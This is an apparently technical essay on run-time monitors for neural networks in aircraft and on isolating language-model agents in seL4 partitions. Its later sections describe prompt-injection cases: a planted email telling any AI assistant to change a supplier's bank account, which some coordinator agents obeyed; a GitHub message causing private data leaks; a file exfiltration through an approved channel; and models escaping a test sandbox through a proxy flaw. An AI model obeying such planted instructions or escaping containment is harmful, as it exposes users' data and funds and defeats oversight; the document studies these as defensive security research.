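Many run-time assurance systems follow a pattern called the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, an unverified controller normally operates the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit. A verified safety controller serves as a backup, and a verified switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft. The unverified controller can be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a human pilot.

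F-16 fighters already have a system of this kind for human pilots. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which contains no machine learning, predicts when the aircraft will hit terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it acts only after a pilot would have, so that it doesn't interfere with missions.

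ASTM International published a version of the idea for unmanned aircraft in 2017, as standard F3269, and revised it in 2021. The standard's term for the unverified part is a "complex function". According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the aim is for the FAA to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that developers could change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. That would suit the runway network, which engineers expect to retrain often.

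The runway system already has most of the parts. The checker is both monitor and switch, and as a backup, flight control can continue on the satellite position or abandon the landing and climb away. Because the checker selects between positions rather than steering commands, it doesn't have to predict how the aircraft will respond. The drawback is that a series of slightly wrong positions, each within the limit, can still carry the aircraft towards the runway's edge, so flight control needs a second monitor that tracks the aircraft itself.

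### When the backup has to take over

A monitor that intervenes only when the aircraft reaches a limit acts too late, because an aircraft can't stop moving sideways immediately. The monitor needs a definition of the states from which the backup can still recover.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a precise test. Engineers define a function h(x) that is zero or more whenever state x is within the limits. A second function, h_b(x), is zero or more only in a smaller group of states where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, such as steady level flight. The monitor then predicts what would happen if the backup took over for T seconds, with φ(θ, x) as the predicted state after θ seconds. State x is recoverable if:

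min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) } ≥ 0

In other words, the backup has to respect every limit on the way and finish in a state where it can remain.

The monitor also has to allow for delay. Let S be the set of recoverable states, and let R(x, Δ) be every state the aircraft could reach from x within time Δ, whatever the network does. The network may keep control only while:

R(x, Δ) ⊆ S

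Here, Δ runs from the current measurement to the next moment at which a takeover could take effect.

For example, suppose the network steers the aircraft along the runway after touchdown, and the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Either controller can change the aircraft's sideways speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The monitor checks every half-second, and a takeover takes effect immediately. The aircraft is now 6 metres from the centreline and moving outwards at 2 metres per second.

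| | Backup takes over now | Backup takes over at the next check, after the worst possible command |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline at takeover | 6 m | 6 + (2 × 0.5) + (½ × 1 × 0.5²) = 7.125 m |
| Outward speed at takeover | 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop moving outwards | 2² ÷ 2 = 2 m | 2.5² ÷ 2 = 3.125 m |
| Greatest distance from centreline | 8 m | 10.25 m |

The monitor has to hand over now, although the aircraft is still 4 metres inside the limit. If it checked every tenth of a second, the worst case would be about 8.4 metres and the network could keep control. More frequent checks therefore reduce unnecessary takeovers. Old or inaccurate measurements increase them, because the monitor has to start from the worst state that the measurement allows. A monitor that relied on the network's own positions would have to allow for images up to 258 ms old.

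### What has to work, and why it needs separate partitions

Simplex requires verifying the parts around the neural network instead of the network itself. Any one of those parts can fail in a way that makes the others useless.

| Trusted part | What its failure could do |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Let a dangerous error through, or take control away for no reason |
| Switch | Leave the network in control after the monitor has ordered a takeover |
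| Backup | Take over and then steer the aircraft off the runway |
| Their sensors and drivers | Hide the danger from the monitor and mislead the backup at the same time |

The monitor needs its own partition because otherwise one fault in the network's software could both produce a wrong position and disable the check. The switch also needs its own partition, and only the switch should have a channel to the controls.

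The backup needs its own time windows in every frame, even though it almost never has control. If it had to wait for the network's partition to stop and then load its program, it could take over too late to recover the aircraft. It should also keep processing sensor data while it waits, so it starts with a current estimate of the aircraft's speed and position.

Putting the monitor and the backup in separate partitions prevents a programming error in one from damaging the other, but it doesn't help if both use the same wrong data. If the runway database gives the wrong position for a threshold, for instance, the monitor may detect no danger and the backup may steer to the wrong place.

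A complicated aircraft may not have a backup controller that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system accepts a new command only if a backup plan starting from the resulting state passes a safety check. If the check fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The backup controller no longer has to be correct every time, but the program that checks the plans and its model of how the aircraft moves must be.

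### Trials of monitored networks

#### Boeing's taxi network

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tested run-time assurance on a Boeing neural network that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

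- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. The system prefers it when it is available and accurate.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, and the system uses it if the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate, and a contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of their correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume normal taxiing.

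To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

Cofer's slides don't give a false-alarm rate. The monitors are also not fully independent, because the vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. One bad reading of the painted line could therefore spread to all three.

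#### How often a monitor was wrong

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) measured errors in a similar system under the same programme. Their network had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable values. The aircraft had to stay within 2 metres of the centreline. A statistical model used the camera image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft was outside this limit or would be within the next two seconds. It raised an alarm when that probability reached 30 per cent. The researchers and their industrial partners chose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often.

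Two versions of the network were tested in a flight simulator. The table converts the results into false alarms (safe positions reported as violations) and missed violations.

| Network's training | Test conditions | Network alone: false alarms | Network alone: missed violations | Monitor: false alarms | Monitor: missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
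| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 17% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 13% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 0% | 99% | 20% | 1% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 0% | 80% | 2% | 20% |

The fourth row shows why a monitor is worth having. Under cloud, the network almost never detected that the aircraft had left the permitted strip, while the monitor missed only one violation in a hundred. But the monitor raised an alarm for one safe position in five, which could repeatedly stop the aircraft on an active runway. In the last row, it missed a fifth of the violations.

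If the monitor's misses are independent, these figures overstate the chance of missing a whole excursion, because the monitor has more chances to detect the excursion while the aircraft stays outside the limit. The misses may not be independent, because successive images look alike. The monitor also uses the same camera as the network, so an obscured lens could cause errors in both.

#### Tests with aircraft

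A later demonstration, part of Collins's work with Boeing, used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how a neural network and a conventional backup each planned a route around the intruder. The run-time assurance software predicted where each plan would take the test aircraft, checked whether it would stay far enough away and selected a plan. The tests included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

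The 2026 F-16 tests by Singletary and colleagues are stronger evidence for the switching rule than for monitoring AI. Their software ran on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within all its limits on acceleration, altitude and position while the pilot deliberately tried to break them. It mixed the pilot's command with the backup's rather than switching abruptly, raising the backup's share from zero to one as the aircraft approached the edge of the recoverable region. The system can supervise a neural network in the same way, but in these flights it supervised a human. It also measured quantities, such as altitude, that aircraft instruments already measure well.

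Boeing's taxi tests in 2025 relied on people as the backup. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that the company demonstrated machine-learning systems on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, in a project with EASA. According to Boeing (2025), the crew confirmed each taxi instruction, then either steered the aircraft or let the automatic system steer. In EASA's description, the crew watches the system throughout and can disconnect it at any time. This is a reasonable way to begin, but developers can't claim credit for an automatic monitor if the system depends on an attentive pilot.

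### Checking a position without another sensor

If satellite navigation fails, the image can still provide a partial check. In a method by Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus, a neural network finds known points in the image, such as the four corners of the runway. A conventional program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from where those points appear.

Four corners give eight measurements, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each. The aircraft's position and orientation together have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the network misplaces one corner, there may be no aircraft position that fits all four corners well. The program measures the mismatch as a residual, r, and rejects the image if ‖r‖ exceeds a threshold, τ. With n points, m unknowns and only ordinary random errors, ‖r‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n − m degrees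 of freedom, so engineers can calculate how often a given threshold will reject a good image. If other instruments supply the orientation, only three unknowns remain and the check has five spare measurements.

Satellite receivers use the same method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to detect a faulty satellite signal. In both uses, the method misses errors that shift all the measurements exactly as a different aircraft position would, because these errors change the computed position without leaving a residual. For example, if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners can fit perfectly while the position is wrong by the distance between the runways.

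Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculate a protection level, a limit that the position error will exceed without detection only with a specified, very small probability. If the protection level is larger than the error the landing can tolerate, called the alert limit, the system reports that no position is available. For an alert limit ℓ, the danger they have to bound is:

P(position error > ℓ and ‖r‖ < τ)

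Without assumptions about which points can fail, the protection level is infinite, because an undetectable error can be any size. The method therefore considers a list of possible faults, such as one misplaced corner, and sets aside a small allowance for combinations it doesn't check. This works well for satellites, which often fail separately. It is less convincing when one network finds all four corners in one image, since glare or an unfamiliar runway could affect them all. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), an earlier paper on this kind of system, found that the check became less effective as errors at different points became more correlated. The network's estimates of its own uncertainty were also slightly overconfident.

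Other monitors try to predict when the network will fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three types to runway detection. One checks whether the aircraft is within its approved operating conditions, such as permitted weather. Another looks for images unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. The types can disagree because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images will therefore reject some correct runway positions and accept some wrong ones.

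Some methods let engineers choose what share of failures a monitor may miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from 50 simulated flights that became unsafe and is meant to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before a failure. The chosen miss rate holds only if real failures resemble the simulated ones. That warning time is also shorter than the half-second delay in the runway example.

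### How often a dangerous position gets through

The following figures are invented. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous position gets through on one approach in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a wrong entry in a runway database that both use. The monitor misses all of those errors and one in 1,000 of the rest:

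0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 in a million. If each flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, the rate per flight hour is half the rate per approach.

| | Independent failures | 1% of errors blind the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Per approach | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Per flight hour | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Against the catastrophic target, 10⁻⁹ | 500 times too high | 5,500 times too high |
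| Against the hazardous target, 10⁻⁷ | 5 times too high | 55 times too high |
| Against the major target, 10⁻⁵ | Meets it | Meets it |

A better monitor would hardly help in the second case. Even if it caught every error except those whose cause also stopped it from detecting them, 10 dangerous positions in a million approaches would still get through. The designers would do better to remove the shared cause or make the network fail less often. To meet the target for catastrophic failures with this network, the monitor could miss only two in every million dangerous errors, including those missed because of the shared cause.

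These probabilities are also hard to measure. About 3,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network's error rate is below one in 1,000. To show the same for the monitor's miss rate, engineers would need the monitor to catch about 3,000 dangerous errors in a row. This network would take about three million approaches to produce that many, so engineers would have to create most of them artificially, and these may not include errors from the shared causes that matter most.

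False alarms limit how strict the monitor can be. If the AI component makes an error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good approaches, there will be about ten false alarms for every real error. Pilots who abandon that many landings unnecessarily may start to distrust the system, and each abandoned landing carries some risk. Designers can estimate how often a monitor will trigger before flight. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* does this for monitors it derives for an aircraft-taxiing network, using the network's measured behaviour.

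### Whether a monitor can replace evidence about the network

Supporters of the architectural approach argue that engineers can verify a small monitor now but have no comparable way to verify a large network. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) describe neural-network controllers as difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria, and base their certification argument on run-time assurance instead. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

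This argument is strongest when the monitor and backup can meet the safety target by themselves. Engineers can then assume that the network is wrong on every approach, so they need no evidence about its error rate. A system that keeps an aircraft above a minimum altitude could plausibly reach this standard, because it needs only reliable altitude measurements and a good model of how the aircraft climbs. With the monitor in the invented example, however, the same assumption gives a dangerous position on one approach in 1,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That design depends on the network being right most of the time, which engineers would have to demonstrate.

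Even if a monitor can catch every dangerous error, its measurement may not be precise enough to replace the network. A satellite position accurate to 5 metres may be enough to keep an aircraft on a runway 45 metres wide, while the network's more precise estimate lets flight control steer more smoothly. Cofer divides the work this way in the taxi system, using the network for performance and the monitors for safety.

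The objection is harder to answer for other visual tasks. A monitor can tell that a network has missed a deer on the runway only by finding the deer itself. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, and Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they supervise. A different sensor sometimes helps. Boeing's experimental taxi system detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, but the company plans to add cameras to identify them. Lidar could show that the network had missed an object, but it would be less useful for checking whether the network had correctly identified a person about to cross.

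Evidence about a small network is easier to obtain. Engineers used a program called Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network mathematically. They confirmed that it always turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it sometimes failed to turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer thinks that networks with a few numerical inputs could eventually qualify for Level A through such methods, but that networks for images can't yet meet the same objectives. Perception networks are therefore the hardest to verify, and they are often the hardest to check in operation too.

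EASA's example of a visual landing system relies mainly on evidence about the network. The system turns off its guidance when an image is unfamiliar or the estimate is too uncertain, and the example concludes that it needs no further layer of protection. This conclusion is easier to accept for guidance shown to a pilot than for direct control of the aircraft. Recent work more commonly holds that designers need both kinds of evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification, and the FAA's June 2026 report calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in the models themselves.

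While the satellite receiver works, the checker can catch large errors in the runway network's positions without knowing how the network made them. Engineers then mainly need to show how often the network is wrong and whether the receiver could fail for the same reason. If the receiver fails, the checker has to reject every position or rely on the image alone. Relying on the image requires evidence about how the network's errors are related, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

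## Running language-model agents in separate partitions

The runway network outputs only a position, which a checker can compare with another measurement. Language-model agents are harder to contain because they choose their own actions and communicate in ordinary language. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) gave every agent and every tool its own partition on seL4 and measured how much this limited attacks.

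### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as one that reads email or makes payments. The program sends the model a request, the conversation so far and a list of the tools. The model either answers or chooses a tool, in which case the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model. In a team, an agent can also hand part of its work to another agent.

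A language model can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, a web page or a file. This is called prompt injection. In one attack that Alhindi describes, an agent read a planted message in a public GitHub repository, then copied data from private repositories into a public one. It could do this because its access token covered them all.

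Training reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single injection attempts against the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on one benchmark. The rate rose to between 5 and 6 per cent when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

A language-model agent resembles red, a component of the 1981 encryption device. Rushby judged red too complex to verify, so he contained it by limiting its channels. An agent is a harder case in one respect, because anyone who can email it can try to redirect it, whereas red would leak only if its own software was faulty or malicious.

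### A partition for every agent and tool

Agent software usually runs all the agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains the authority of all of them. Alhindi used seL4's Microkit, a toolkit for building systems with a fixed set of partitions. Most of the steps for an aircraft computer have a counterpart:

| Aircraft computer | Agent team |
|---|---|
| A partition for each function | A partition for each agent and each tool |
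| Channels fixed by the integrator | A capability for each tool function that an agent may call |
| A port that one partition writes and another reads | A memory region that one agent writes and another reads |
| Fixed time windows | A limited budget of processor time for each agent |
| Health monitor | A supervisor that can stop one agent without stopping the others |
| Configuration tables | A system description that lists every partition, channel and memory region |

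The example is a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. A coordinator takes requests from the user and divides the work. An email agent reads suppliers' messages, an invoice agent compares invoices with the firm's orders and receipts, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. Their tools are the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, the bank and a ledger that records who did what.

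Each time an agent calls a function, the kernel checks that the agent has a capability for it. The email agent has a capability only for the inbox, so it cannot make a payment even if a message leads its model to try. The bank has four separate functions, so the approval agent can approve payments and the payment agent can make them, but neither can do both. This split is weaker than requiring two people, because both agents use the same model and the same text could mislead both.

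The bank has to know which agent approved a payment, and a hijacked agent could lie about its name. Each capability therefore carries a badge, a number that the agent can't change. The kernel passes the badge to the tool with every call, and the tool looks it up in a table made before start-up. This way, the ledger records the partition that made the call, even if the agent gives a false name in its message.

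A tool call makes the caller wait for the reply, so it is unsuitable for handing work to another agent that may take minutes. Agents instead use a pair of memory regions, one for the task and one for the reply. Each agent can write only to its own region, so the other knows who wrote the message. If an agent tries to write to the wrong region, the kernel stops it and informs the supervisor.

Each agent has a budget of 20 ms of processor time in each period. Tools run on the caller's budget, so an agent that floods the bank with calls uses up only its own time. The budget limits how much time an agent gets but does not fix when it runs, which is enough for an office task but would not be enough for flight control.

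**Configuration.** The designer writes a short policy file listing each agent's tools and the agents it may hand work to. A program turns this file into the system description. Even this small team needs 22 partitions, half of them for drivers and networking, with 43 channels and 74 memory regions. A person can review the policy file, but Microkit's full list of capabilities is 60,207 lines long, so realistically only a program can check it.

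### Checking the whole team before it starts

Meta's Rule of Two is a guideline for limiting the harm from prompt injection. Under this rule, no agent should have all three of these powers: reading text from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and changing something or sending information out. If an agent had all three, an attacker's text could steer actions that involve private data.

Every agent in the payment team satisfies the rule on its own, but agents pass text to one another. Alhindi's program therefore draws a graph of the team. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to a memory region that the second reads, or to a tool that the second reads. The program then finds two groups:

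- R(U) contains every agent that untrusted text can reach.
- R(P) contains every agent that private data can reach.

The team breaks the rule if some agent a belongs to both groups and can also change something:

a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P), and a can call a function that changes state.

| Agent | Untrusted input it reads | Private data it can reach | What it can change | Keeps the rule within the team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
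| Email | Inbox | None | Nothing | Yes |
| Invoice | None directly | Records | Ledger | No |
| Coordinator | None directly | Bank status | Ledger, list of payees, whether other agents run | No |
| Approval | None directly | Records | Approvals, ledger | No |
| Payment | None directly | Bank status | Payments, ledger | No |

Text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read. This shared record completes a path that nobody intended, as the maintenance log did in the runway system when a designer let flight control read it.

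The program reads the same description that the kernel enforces, so the graph includes every path between partitions that the kernel allows. The program's answer still depends on people labelling the tools correctly. For example, if the firm's records contained text written by suppliers, labelling them only "private" would hide a second source of untrusted input. A warning means only that untrusted text could reach an agent, not that the agent's model would follow instructions in it.

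#### Forty runs with a planted note

Alhindi tested the prediction with a malicious email from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice, a claim that the supplier had a new bank account, and an instruction for any AI assistant to update the account before approving the invoice. The inbox also held two legitimate invoices, and the user asked the coordinator to process all the invoices.

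The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of those runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of the 7 it also replaced the accounts of the two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have used the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. The design explains this result, because the parser has no field that could carry the note. Forty runs alone could not rule out an occasional failure. This works because the team needs only a few facts from each email. An agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint needs the complaint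 itself, so the designer would have to remove the agent's access to private data, its power to act, or the links that carry its text to agents with both.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent a task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data it reads. Alhindi used its banking and workplace-chat sections, running each of the 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack three times. The agent ran in a partition on seL4, while the simulated bank and chat service ran outside it.

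The agent had capabilities for every function in one arrangement and only the capabilities the task needed in the other. The model saw the full list of functions in both, so only the capabilities differed. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, to simulate an attacker who controls the agent's code.

| Result | Every function allowed | Only the functions the task needs |
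|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the attacker's script | 248 of 249 | 67 of 249 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded 52 per cent of the time in the ordinary version of AgentDojo. With restricted capabilities, the model attempted 2,095 calls that its partition did not allow, and the kernel blocked them all.

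Most of the improvement came directly from the refusals. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function allowed, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the planted instruction on that run.

The scripted attack is a better test of isolation because it doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled. The kernel stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that had worked before (73 per cent). The other 67 used only functions that the task needed, as did every successful attack on the model. In about half of those successful attacks on the model, the agent called the payment function it needed to pay a bill but named the attacker as the recipient.

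The restrictions may also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. The completion rate fell from 68 to 58 per cent. This fall was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. Some tasks failed because the model chose a function it did not need and the kernel refused the call. Showing the model only the functions it may use might prevent some of these failures, but Alhindi did not test this.

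### What the experiments leave uncertain

All the agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model would probably follow fewer planted instructions, so the kernel would have fewer attacks to prevent. Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's own solution to that task. A designer who doesn't know the task in advance would have to allow more functions, so more attacks could succeed. The payment-team experiment used one team and one malicious email.

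The software was a debug build running on an emulated 64-bit Arm computer. seL4's proofs don't cover that configuration, and the work to verify Microkit's set-up code is unfinished. The results demonstrate the design but don't provide the assurance of a verified kernel. Alhindi published no performance figures because timings from an emulator would mean little.

The largest gap is that the agents reached the language model through a relay program on the host computer, outside seL4. The relay holds the access key, and every conversation passes through it. It can't call the bank itself, but an attacker who controlled it could forge the model's replies to every agent. Together, the agents can register a payee, approve a payment and make it, so forged replies would probably be enough to steal money. The trusted computing base for preventing theft therefore includes the relay and the host.

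### Containers and lightweight virtual machines

Most agents today run in containers or lightweight virtual machines. A container separates programs but shares the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape. gVisor reduces the risk by handling a container's requests in a separate program, which slows software that makes many requests. A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker also has to break through the hypervisor. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses one called Firecracker, which starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own machine. *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial services that use Firecracker for agents. All of these can run ordinary Linux software, unlike Alhindi's system, but they usually put one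 boundary around an agent and all its tools.

Reports conflict on how well these boundaries hold. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products held but its own additions failed, and it recommends mature tools over custom ones. seL4 is mature by that standard, but a team of agents built on it also needs new tool programs, a policy generator and a relay. In the July 2026 incident that Alhindi cites, the only permitted way out of a test environment was a proxy, and OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in it that a verified kernel would not have fixed.

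The Airlock design keeps Linux but moves enforcement outside the agent's virtual machine. A second virtual machine handles all the agent's file and network access, holds its passwords and keeps the log. Hardware and firmware protect the two machines from each other and from the host. An agent that takes over its own machine's kernel still can't change the access rules.

Unlike Alhindi, the researchers measured speed. Across 12 tasks, average completion time rose 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local processing took a third longer, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. This supports Alhindi's expectation that the kernel's checks would take little time compared with the model's response. The researchers used a development board that imitates the required hardware, and they did not test attacks. The second machine also runs a complete Linux kernel, so its trusted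 base is much larger than seL4.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

#### Tasks change

An integrator fixes an aircraft's configuration long before a flight, and engineers can test it thoroughly. But an agent's tasks may change within a day, for example from booking travel to editing a spreadsheet. If one set of permissions has to cover both tasks, an attacker who hijacks the agent during one can use the tools for the other.

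Fixed permissions suit a team with one job, such as an accounts office or a support desk. For other work, a designer could prepare several configurations and choose between them, much as some avionics systems switch between verified schedules. seL4 can also create capabilities while the system runs and revoke them later, but then no one could read the full policy in a file before start-up, and the whole-team check would have to be repeated after every change.

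*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating permissions for each task. Before an agent starts, a manifest lists the data it may read, where it may send results, how much computing it may use and which actions need a person's approval. The system creates interfaces only for those items and can revoke them. A small kernel would isolate agents and give them predictable time slices. The proposal assumes that the manifests can be trusted, which leaves the hardest decision, what to permit, to whoever writes them. If a language model writes a manifest after reading an attacker's email, the attacker may influence the permissions.

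Another approach keeps the channels fixed and changes the rules for what may pass through them. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents firmware that lets the owners of several virtual machines declare which ones may communicate, directly or through others. A trusted component on a permitted path, such as a network filter, can update its own rules while the system runs. If the filter is correct, these updates preserve the part of the configuration that engineers can check in advance.

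#### Channels carry free text

The checker can reject a runway position that is too far from the satellite measurement because the position is just a few numbers, but no similar test can determine whether a paragraph contains a harmful instruction. The kernel controls which partitions may send or read the paragraph, but does not check its meaning.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files inside a virtual machine, leaked files through a permitted network channel. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the transfer because Anthropic's service was an approved destination. The isolation worked as designed, but the designers had not considered everything the permitted channel allowed. Anthropic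 changed the filter to accept only the key issued to that virtual machine.

That repair checks the contents of a request as well as its destination. Podala Narasimha proposes similar rules for agents that manage servers. For example, an agent may change the number of copies of a program but may not set the number to zero. The rule applies to the values the agent supplies with a call, so it can stop misuse of a permitted function. The paper gives no measurements of how well such rules work.

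Alhindi suggests putting argument rules in a trusted partition that agents can't bypass, which would make it a guard like the runway checker. The rules could also depend on where a value came from. CaMeL, an earlier system that Alhindi discusses, plans a task from the user's request alone and tracks the origin of each value, so it can refuse a payment whose recipient came from an email. This would stop many of the payment attacks that remained on AgentDojo. But a genuine bill also names its recipient, so the guard would need another source, such as a list of approved payees, to tell a genuine bill from an attack. Someone would then have to protect that list, which the note in Alhindi's experiment targeted.

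Partitions also don't separate information inside one agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that the agents it studied put all their tool results in one shared conversation, with no deliberate isolation. It suggests giving each tool call only the text it needs. A designer can approximate this by dividing the work among more agents, although text can also pass through each link between them.

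#### Models run on shared or remote hardware

The runway network fits inside its partition, but a large language model usually runs on accelerators in a data centre. Separate partitions don't isolate two agents from each other inside a model service they both use. An agent's 20 ms budget covers only its own program, not the much longer time the model spends on the agent's requests. The relay or the model service would need its own limits to stop one agent from using up the allowance they all share.

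*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs a small model locally, with the agent, the model and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines on one device. This added less than 5.15 per cent to response times compared with ordinary processes. However, the larger of the two models tested had only about a billion parameters and ran on the processor cores of a slow prototype board, where a typical answer took between about five and eight minutes. Protected access to accelerators will require future hardware.

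*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for large models that might try to escape. The model's software and the hypervisor would run on different processor cores with separate memory, which removes many of the shared caches that can leak information. The model could reach a GPU or a network only through capabilities, and the hypervisor would examine every request. The paper calls for the hypervisor to be formally verified.

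Guillotine is a design that nobody has built. GPUs do most of a large model's computation, so examining every request to them could be slow. The trusted base also includes a detector for dangerous behaviour, which the paper leaves largely unspecified. Engineers might be able to prove that the hypervisor enforces the detector's decisions, but they would need separate evidence that those decisions are right.
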